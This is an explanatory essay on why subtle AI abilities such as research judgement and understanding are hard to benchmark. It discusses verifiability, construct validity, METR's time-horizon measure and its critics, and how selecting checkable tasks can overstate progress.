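# Benchmarking subtle AI capabilities, and what the difficulty means for models of AI progress

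## Why some abilities are easy to test and others are not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is the usual way to compare AI models and track their progress. A new benchmark is typically too hard for most models at first. Scores rise as developers improve their systems, until the best models reach the top of the scale and someone has to write a harder test. Benchmarks work for abilities such as arithmetic and programming, because an answer key or a computer program can settle whether a model succeeded. They work much less well for judgement, understanding what a client needs, or knowing which scientific question is worth a year's effort. Subtle capabilities are abilities like these, where people can recognise good performance better than they can specify it. The difficulty of testing them also matters for forecasts of AI progress, which rely heavily on benchmark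 trends.

### Two tasks side by side

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The goal stays fixed, and contestants may change only the training method. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standardised hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

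Suppose a funder has two research proposals and money for one, and a person or an AI model must judge which deserves it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of judgment in AI safety research. The best model tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

The speedrun is a checkable task, meaning that a program can score the result quickly and reliably. Its ground truth (the answers or outcomes against which a scorer compares each response) is the measured time. A funder has no comparable way to measure the merit of a proposal. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences as their ground truth, and a test-maker could instead wait to see how the funded projects turn out, but both are proxies.

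A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, and its validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. A score that is easy to check can still have low validity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set six models to work on an already heavily optimised version of the speedrun. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. Originality hardly matters if the construct is skill at speeding up this one program, but it does matter if the construct is skill at machine learning research, and a speedrun time does not measure it.

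### What stands in the way of a test

Judging proposals is part of research taste, which is roughly skill at choosing fruitful questions and experiments. The first difficulty in testing it is that published definitions differ, which leads to different tests. An entry on the web forum LessWrong, *Research Taste*, describes an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, define it as the ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit. Editors and funders use this ability daily, but the paper adds that nobody has successfully articulated it. The definition in *IdeaTaste* (2026) also covers choosing what to read and which methods to try. In the IdeaTaste benchmark, models write proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025, and are scored on how closely those proposals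 match what the same research communities published in 2026. A model could do badly on this test and still be good at picking the better of two finished proposals.

Even with the definition settled, the right answer often depends on facts outside the question. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Their example is a software maintainer fixing a bug, who remembers earlier bugs, knows the code, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to decide between a quick patch and a thorough repair. Whether a given patch is the right choice could therefore depend on the company. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long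 as the maintainers. A test-maker can write the context into the task, but then the test doesn't measure whether the model can work out which facts matter, which is part of the ability under test.

Two experts given the same definition and the same briefing may still make different choices. This makes an answer key unreliable as ground truth, because a model's answer that contradicts the key may be a mistake, or it may be what other experts in the field would have chosen.

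Outcomes could settle such disputes if they came in time. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits a general population. Research funding has a worse version of this problem, because a rejected proposal rarely becomes a project, so nobody finds out how it would have gone. Even IdeaTaste's one-year wait is long for a field where developers replace their models several times a year.

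A test also needs a capable grader, and for now people can often still do the grading. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But once a model's judgement is better than the grader's, the grader has no good way to tell an unusually deep proposal from one that only sounds deep. Research on aligning models smarter than people, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls scalable oversight, faces the same difficulty. Speedruns avoid this problem because a person who could never have invented a speed-up can still read the clock.

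### Easy to check, easy to train

How easily a task can be checked also affects how fast models improve at it, through a training method called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. For example, a model might write a hundred versions of a function. A computer tests each one, rewards those that pass, and moves on to the next problem without a person reading any of the code. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy describes this as practice and lists its conditions: the learner must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. A funder's decision meets none of these conditions if the reward has to come from the project's real outcome.

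In 2025, Wei generalized this observation as the "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easily anyone can verify the result. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and others, such as writing an essay whose every statement needs fact-checking, are the reverse. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties, and the speedrun and the funding decision differ on all five.

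| Property in Wei's list | Speedrun | Choosing a proposal by its outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Less training time is better | Experts disagree about what counts as success |
| Checking is fast | About two minutes for a record-level run | Years |
| A checker can handle many solutions at once | As many as the hardware allows | Every outcome needs a funded team |
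| The check tracks quality closely | Mostly, though METR found that apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise | Luck and execution count as well as the idea |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Time saved gives a fine scale | Projects succeed in different ways |

How easy a task is to verify can change. Wei points out that people can make later checking easy by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. For some tasks, such preparation makes checking only partly easier.

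Wei's historical evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei also observes, virtually every popular benchmark of the past decade has the first four properties, so there are hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with. "Proportional" also cannot be taken literally, because nobody has a unit of verifiability. The mechanism is more convincing. When answers can be checked quickly and accurately, a model can take many training steps, each with a lot of information in it. But this mechanism concerns direct training on a task. As Karpathy notes, a model may also acquire an ability by imitating people or by generalising from other training, and the law does not determine how much it acquires that way.

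A reliable scorer that is easy to run can provide the reward during training and also grade a benchmark, so the abilities that improve fastest tend to be the ones that researchers measure best. This can make benchmarks misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a job is checkable and that models begin with a 40% error rate on both halves. Each year, errors fall by half on the checkable half and by a tenth on the rest. After three years, the error rates are 5% and about 29%. A benchmark made up of checkable tasks would show an eightfold improvement, while errors across the whole job would have fallen from 40% to about 17%, a factor of a little over two. The size of this discrepancy depends on carry-over, the extent to which gains on checkable tasks bring gains in subtle capabilities. With full carry-over, the two halves would improve together and the benchmark would be a fair guide.

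Steve Newman argued in early 2025 that tests cover what is easy to measure, that models quickly reach top scores on those tests because developers can most easily train them there, and that forecasters then talk about human-level AI without having described what humans do. Newman's essay in Second Thoughts, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, tries to start that description (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can). For example, a founder must decide when to stay the course and when to change plan, and a support specialist has to know when to escalate a problem and exactly what help to ask for. Newman and a group of people from AI companies, universities and business knew of no benchmark that called for insightful writing, judgement or learning on the job.

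That list came from a discussion rather than a measurement, and it reflects the models of the time. The essay opens with a quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. A mathematician commenting on the essay objected that any person who proved such a conjecture would show judgement, insight and a grip on complexity, which Newman had all listed as missing. If AI also needs those abilities for such a proof, success would be evidence that work on checkable problems can produce them. Forecasters could infer much less about AI's judgement elsewhere if it can reach a proof by some other route.

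The lack of a benchmark may also make an ability seem less important, so fewer people want to build a benchmark for it. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Ehud Reiter reports that he tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotionally appropriate writing, which matters a good deal when AI systems write for patients.

### The time horizon

The time horizon, the measure forecasters now use most for long-run progress, also depends on checkable tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it because an ordinary benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track models for long. A test that GPT-2 could begin to pass in 2019 would be too easy to measure the abilities of a 2025 model. Human working time puts both models on a common scale.

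The calculation starts with how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, from picking out the shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to rewriting a trading simulation to run many times faster (eight hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and for most tasks the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt counts for less. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

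Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Every run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task gives partial scores, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human performance. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

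Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Those two horizons imply a β of about 1, which gives predicted success rates of roughly one in three on two-hour tasks and one in five on four-hour tasks.

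Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew nearly exponentially for models released from 2019 to early 2025, doubling about every 212 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

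METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and that a model usually finishes in far less than two hours. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, so models are being compared with new contractors rather than experienced employees.

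The choice of tasks matters more for subtle capabilities. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein gave several reasons for testing mainly software tasks: the dangers that most worry METR depend on software skills, developers focus their efforts there, and a program can check the output, whereas it is very hard to write code that can judge whether a short story is good. Rein accepted that this choice may overstate what models can do elsewhere, but suggested that if the training methods are general, developers might extend them to other work fairly easily. Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, was less optimistic, and thought that models might be less capable at other kinds of work and also improve more slowly.

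Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear feedback or a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This is some evidence against Newman's worry, but only within the range the tasks cover, so it does not settle the question.

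Forecasters need to know whether performance in real work trails benchmark performance by a level gap or a rate gap. With a level gap, the ratio between the two stays constant. If the horizon in real work were always an eighth of the measured one, and both doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by a steady 12 months. With a rate gap, performance in real work improves more slowly, so the delay keeps growing. Telling the two apart requires some measure of the work that benchmarks leave out. Can researchers measure subtle capabilities well enough to provide one, and what should forecasters do while the measurements are still bad?

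## Defining the ability before testing it

Psychologists have long tried to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly. They could check some tests against a later outcome, such as whether high scorers on a pilot selection test went on to pass flight training. A trait such as anxiety has no single outcome of this kind. Sweating and sleeplessness are signs of anxiety, but an anxious person may have neither, and a fever can also cause both.

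### A network of expected relations

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A tester should set out how the construct ought to relate to other constructs and to things people can observe, and then check whether the scores fit. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores on an anxiety test rise before an examination, fall after successful treatment and have little to do with vocabulary. Each prediction that holds up supports both the test and the theory. If a prediction fails, either may be wrong, and the tester needs more evidence to find out which.

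One could draw a similar network for research judgement. Models with more of it should waste fewer experiments and predict results more accurately. Their rankings of proposals should improve when they learn more about the funder's aims, and should not change when an author rewrites a weak proposal in more confident prose. No single relation defines research judgement, but a test whose scores fitted all of them would be far more credible than one that only looked sensible.

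Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for a test's validity, and four matter most here. The first is content validity, the degree to which the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model works with larger numbers, which such models struggle with.

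Convergent validity is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. The TASTE and IdeaTaste benchmarks are both meant to measure research taste, so they should rank models in roughly the same order. If they don't, at least one of them is measuring something else, or "research taste" refers to more than one ability.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores are unrelated to whatever the theory says they should be unrelated to. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a set format, which some models have difficulty producing, so a low score may reflect poor formatting rather than poor reasoning. Discriminant validity is especially hard to establish for AI because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and statisticians can extract a single general ability from scores on many benchmarks.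 If a judgement test ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does, the judgement test may be measuring judgement or only this general ability.

Predictive validity is how well a test forecasts later performance outside the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) considers someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because it scored well on reasoning. Justifying that choice requires evidence that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

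### How benchmark makers define their constructs

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply evidence like this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those for relevance, leaving 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the construct, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

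About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and about a third compared models with people. These percentages are approximate because agreement was moderate when reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

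Only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission matters most for small benchmarks. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so another model that scores 74% may be no better. The scoring methods also fit the earlier observation that most benchmarks are easy to verify. In 81% of papers, at least some scores came from exact matching against an answer key, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

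The first of the review's eight recommendations is that benchmark makers state precisely what they are measuring and what they exclude, and measure any component abilities separately. They should also control for unrelated skills, choose a representative sample of tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, and check for contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. Once they have scores, they should compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure.

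Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of solving such problems, though contamination has probably inflated scores over time. GSM8K's creators attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest assessing the effect of each. Treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general requires a further argument.

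### Does a capability claim need a network?

Freiesleben argues that broad claims about a model's abilities need more than a definition. People who hear that a model can reason tend to assume that it also has the related abilities a human reasoner would have. A researcher who uses the word should therefore specify how reasoning relates to those abilities and test those relations.

Freiesleben illustrates the four-step procedure with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. First, the researcher takes a network from the theory. Second, the researcher builds and validates a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Third, the researcher checks whether reasoning scores correlate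 with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. Fourth, the researcher investigates any mismatch and revises either the benchmarks or the network. Some studies suggest one such mismatch, that language models can combine very strong reasoning with very weak working memory.

This account has two main rivals. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and that researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, avoids that difficulty by making validity depend on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben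 objects that this gives too little help in working out what the construct is. The inferential account is partly compatible with the network account, since Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

The network account is hard to apply to subtle capabilities. Researchers have no theory of research judgement as well tested as Cattell–Horn–Carroll is for human reasoning. Freiesleben notes that it is easy to run many benchmarks on the same model, but there are far fewer independent models than people, and many of them share training methods and data. A correlation across models may mostly reflect the difference between older and newer models. A forecaster may do better starting with the inferential account, because a forecast usually depends on a specific claim, such as that higher scorers will make better research decisions. Researchers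 can collect evidence for that claim before anyone has a full theory of research judgement.

### Understanding: two studies and one model

Researchers can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model understands something. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance as ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. The first program understands falling objects better if understanding consists of good performance, but the second does if understanding consists of having the right internal model, in which case test scores are only indirect evidence of it.

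Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when a few exam questions are enough to establish that someone understands a concept. They define an interpretation, f, as a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which any person whose f matches f\* on the whole set must have f = f\*. Such sets can exist because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f ≠ f\*.

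The experiment tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When the models then had to use those concepts, they failed 40% of the time both when writing an example to order and when editing one. When classifying examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

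Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, replies that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models. The post also halves the failure rates for all three tasks to undo the scaling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had not scaled the rates for writing and editing examples, so those two 40% figures should not be halved.

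The missing baseline is a serious gap because the argument depends on a claim about people. Some indirect evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers the rule that transforms one grid into another. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) classified 2,456 rules that people gave for these puzzles. About 90% were correct and used the intended idea, 5% were correct in an unintended way, and 5% were wrong. People's unintended rules referred to objects about as much as their intended ones did, while models' unintended rules did so much less. So people also take shortcuts, though perhaps different ones from models.

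Two other replies question what the failures imply. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people, so failing some tasks does not establish that an ability is absent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that different mechanisms inside a model may support explaining a concept and applying it. In the rhyme example, the mechanism needed to write the poem might be missing, or it might be present but inactive, misapplied or overridden by another. People's ability to explain something is also an imperfect guide to their ability to do it, but Queloz and Beckmann expect it to be a less reliable guide in language models. Even if these replies are right, a test-maker should not infer that a model has good judgement because it can describe good judgement eloquently.

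Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the opposite suspicion, that models only recombine superficial patterns in their training text. They described invented languages to four models, one of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave the models no sample outputs and designed the rules so that familiar English patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

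One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. When GPT-4o wrote an ordinary story, none of the letter pairs in a typical output came from the rare list. When the prompt included the list but asked for ordinary English, the share was 0.2%. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share was 57%, so seeing the list cannot by itself explain the result. In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each normal one, and they used verbs less closely related to the normal ones when the instructions stressed that the two should be unrelated.

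The translation tasks were harder. One combined about 17 constraints and required an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring similarity to the answer key, the median answer scored 0.65 for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for two other models. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes follow the meaning of a new rule, but they state that they are not claiming this is human-like understanding.

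GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and the results do not contradict each other. If understanding a concept means applying it correctly wherever it is relevant, GPT-4o's failures are strong evidence that it lacks understanding. If understanding means being able to use a new rule at all without having seen examples, GPT-4o met that standard for some of the rules. A researcher who chose the definition after seeing the scores could support either conclusion.

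These failure rates also should not be assumed to apply to current models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that on one group of ConceptARC puzzles, which test ideas such as "above" and "below", Qwen3-32B scored about 13% and the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 66%.

### Judgement: predicting and weighing

In ordinary usage, good judgement includes both working out what is likely to happen and deciding how much each outcome matters. These two abilities need different tests. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call the first "prediction" and only the second "judgement".

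Suppose project A has a 10% chance of a major discovery, project B has a 60% chance of a modest one, and a failed project is worth nothing. A funder who multiplies each value by its probability should prefer A only if a major discovery is worth more than six times as much as a modest one. Two funders who accept the same probabilities can still choose differently if one thinks a major discovery is worth ten times as much and the other thinks four. The results of many such projects would help show whether the probabilities were accurate, but not which funder was right about the values.

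Forecasting questions provide good ground truth for prediction once events resolve them, but they barely test weighing. A benchmark based on experts' choices tests both without separating them. When a model disagrees with an expert, it may have predicted badly, or it may have predicted well but given more weight to something the expert cares less about.

Much of the weighing is arguably prediction. The value of a modest discovery, for instance, depends partly on what other scientists will do with it. Careful analysis can therefore often shrink disagreement about values, but some will remain whenever goods compete, as when a medical trial can be faster or safer but not both. If a model is working for a client, the choice of weights belongs to the client. A test-maker can state the weights in the task and check whether the model's decision follows from them, or withhold them and see whether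 the model asks for them.

### Research judgement in parts

A workable definition of research judgement is the ability to choose questions, methods and next steps that serve stated aims better than the available alternatives, given what the researcher could know at the time. Because choices are judged by what the researcher could know, a sensible project can fail without counting as a bad choice. Stating the aims prevents disagreements about values from being mistaken for errors of prediction. The definition has parts that a test-maker could examine separately.

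| Part | Possible test | What a high score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Describe a finished but unpublished experiment and ask for the probability of each result | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Estimating feasibility | Ask how long a project will take and where it will get stuck, then compare with what happened | Whether the model would have found an easier route |
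| Finding flaws | Plant a serious error in a study design | Whether the model notices errors the test-maker did not think of |
| Weighing aims | Change the funder's stated priorities and see whether the ranking changes to match | Whether the priorities are good ones |
| Choosing the next step | Stop the record of a real project at a decision point and ask what to do | How the other options would have turned out |
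| Finding questions | Ask experts to compare the model's questions with those of human researchers | Whether the questions prove fruitful years later |

Separate scores would be more informative than a single total, because a model might be excellent at finding flaws and poor at finding questions. But testing each task separately also removes part of the difficulty, because in a real project nobody announces that the design contains an error or that it is time to reconsider the plan. A model could succeed at every task in the table when prompted and still fail to notice which one a situation calls for.

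The list of parts may also be incomplete in ways that nobody can specify. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise one face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on tacit knowledge when they choose a problem, because they have to sense that something is worth finding before anyone has found it. If so, even excellent researchers will leave something out when they describe their own judgement. This is a problem for content validity, because test-makers then have no complete list to check their tasks against.

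An ability that relies on tacit knowledge can still be tested. Polanyi also described a police method in which witnesses who could not describe a face picked out matching features from a collection of pictures. Researchers can similarly choose between two proposals without being able to explain all their reasons. A test-maker could ask several researchers to rate proposals on each part of the definition and to make an overall choice. If their overall choices agreed more often than their ratings would predict, they would probably share a criterion missing from the definition, although it might reflect a fashion in their field rather than skill.

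## Choosing tasks that call for judgement

Suppose a hospital's online booking system has become slow, and a manager asks an engineer to fix it. The engineer has to find out which delays bother patients and staff, decide whether a quick repair is good enough, get help from the team that runs the database, and avoid breaking anything on a busy Monday morning. A benchmark version might supply the code and require a page that loads in under half a second. Both versions call for programming skill, but the benchmark leaves out most of the decisions. Test-makers have a practical reason for each omission.

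### What a usable task leaves out

Automatic scoring probably removes the most judgement from a task. A scoring program needs a fixed target, so somebody must decide in advance, for example, that loading time is what matters and that half a second is fast enough. Kwa and colleagues (2025) list automatic scoring among five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. They think it tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements, because it restricts the form a solution can take.

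METR also makes its briefs self-contained, because neither the models nor the people who supply comparison times know the project, and the tasks should be fair to both. But if the brief for the booking system mentions a missing database index, the engineer already knows where to look.

The other items on Kwa and colleagues' list concern the setting. None of their tasks involved other autonomous agents, so a model never had to predict what a colleague or competitor would do. The environment typically changed only when the model acted, so plans rarely went out of date. Few tasks required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made the human comparison runs more expensive. At the hospital, a bad change could lose people's appointments, so the engineer must judge which changes are safe to try, whereas a model working on a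 copy can try them all and keep the fastest.

Tasks taken from real projects still have the problem if the test-maker then filters them. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified draws on large open-source projects, but Kwa and colleagues note that its makers kept only tasks that were well specified and that a program could check. That filter would probably exclude a request if the maintainers disagreed about what the fix should do.

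Choosing tasks that are easy to score creates a selection bias. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong proposal, calls a task "fuzzier" the harder it is to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a model has reached it. It suggests that long software projects are fuzzier than short ones. If so, the long tasks in a benchmark represent real work less well than the short tasks do. Models also tend to do best when they can check their own progress, which many benchmark tasks allow. Selecting for easy scoring therefore unintentionally selects for the work that models do best.

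### How much the selection can hide

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of the tasks in a job are checkable and an AI model succeeds at 90% of them, while it succeeds at 30% of the other tasks. If c is the checkable share, B the success rate on checkable tasks and U the success rate on the rest, then success across the job is

J = cB + (1 − c)U = 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.54

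The model would score 90% on a benchmark of checkable tasks, although it succeeds at only 54% of the whole job. A year later, a new model scores 98% on the checkable tasks and 35% on the others. The failure rate on the benchmark has fallen by four fifths, from 10% to 2%. Success across the whole job has risen only to about 60%, which cuts the failure rate there by about 13%. Without improvement on the other tasks, a perfect benchmark score would raise success across the job only to 61%.

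This calculation treats each task as useful on its own, but in many projects a single failure spoils the whole result. If a project consists of two checkable tasks and three others, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that everything succeeds almost doubles, from about 2% to about 4%, but a client would still have little reason to hand over the project.

Correcting the benchmark would require both c and U. Surveys of how people spend their working time could give a rough value for c. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to areas of work and skills, and compared them with where people are employed. But a benchmark could match the labour market perfectly by occupation and still contain only the checkable part of each occupation. Nobody can estimate U without a way to grade the tasks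 that the benchmark left out.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues used messiness ratings to try to find out how much these missing features matter. They chose factors they expected to be more common in real work and to affect how well models do. Two METR contractors and a researcher recorded which factors were present in each task that takes people about a minute or more. A task's score is the number of factors present.

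Some factors are closely related to judgement. One applies when a model could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless, such as a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to write a single word. Another applies when a model must trade off two goals without knowing how much weight the scorer gives each. Other factors, such as whether a model has to modify its own code, have little to do with judgement. Because all 16 factors count equally, two tasks with the same score can differ greatly in how much judgement they need.

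After adjusting for task length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional messiness factor reduced success by roughly 8%, and that messiness explained about a quarter of the remaining variation. They call the linear relationship a rough approximation, and it would be unwise to extend it far. Writing a good research paper would involve about 6 to 12 more factors than their average task, so the line would predict success 47% to 96% lower. No task in the set was messy enough to show which end of that range is more accurate.

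The similar rate of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks matters more for forecasts. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves of the set from January 2023 onwards. If this held for all real work, messiness would lower success rates without slowing their improvement, and benchmark trends would be a good guide to the speed of progress.

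The result may not hold so widely. A program could score every task, even in the messier half, so the comparison cannot show what happens on tasks that no program can score, which matter most for subtle capabilities. Equal gains in percentage points may also hide unequal progress. A rise from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds of success by about 16, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by 6. Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to detect large differences in trend, and they say that progress could still be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

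The factors may also fit some generations of models better than others. Kwa and colleagues chose them partly because the models of the time seemed to struggle with them, so they expect the scores to predict less well for much earlier or later models. In one small experiment, extra mess helped o1, an OpenAI model. The task was to find a fact in a named report among a set of files. The researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it searched more widely.

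### Witkin's criticism and METR's answer

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these problems make the time-horizon results nearly worthless. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin considers that half more realistic and thinks its results should have been the headline. His objection is fair if a time horizon is read as a measure of ordinary work. But the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so some of the low success rate is due to length. And a low success rate in one year could be followed by either fast or slow improvement.

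Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human completion times. The 97 tasks that supplied most of the longer times had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each, mostly by people from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that hourly pay gave anyone who did not expect to win the speed bonus a reason to work slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also suspects that models had seen the solutions to some tasks in training.

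Witkin argues that the error in METR's human times may vary with task length. Specialists might be only a little faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but much faster on long ones. The long tasks would then be shorter than METR believed, and progress would be slower than METR estimated. A constant error would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin adds that METR's error bars do not include uncertainty about the human times.

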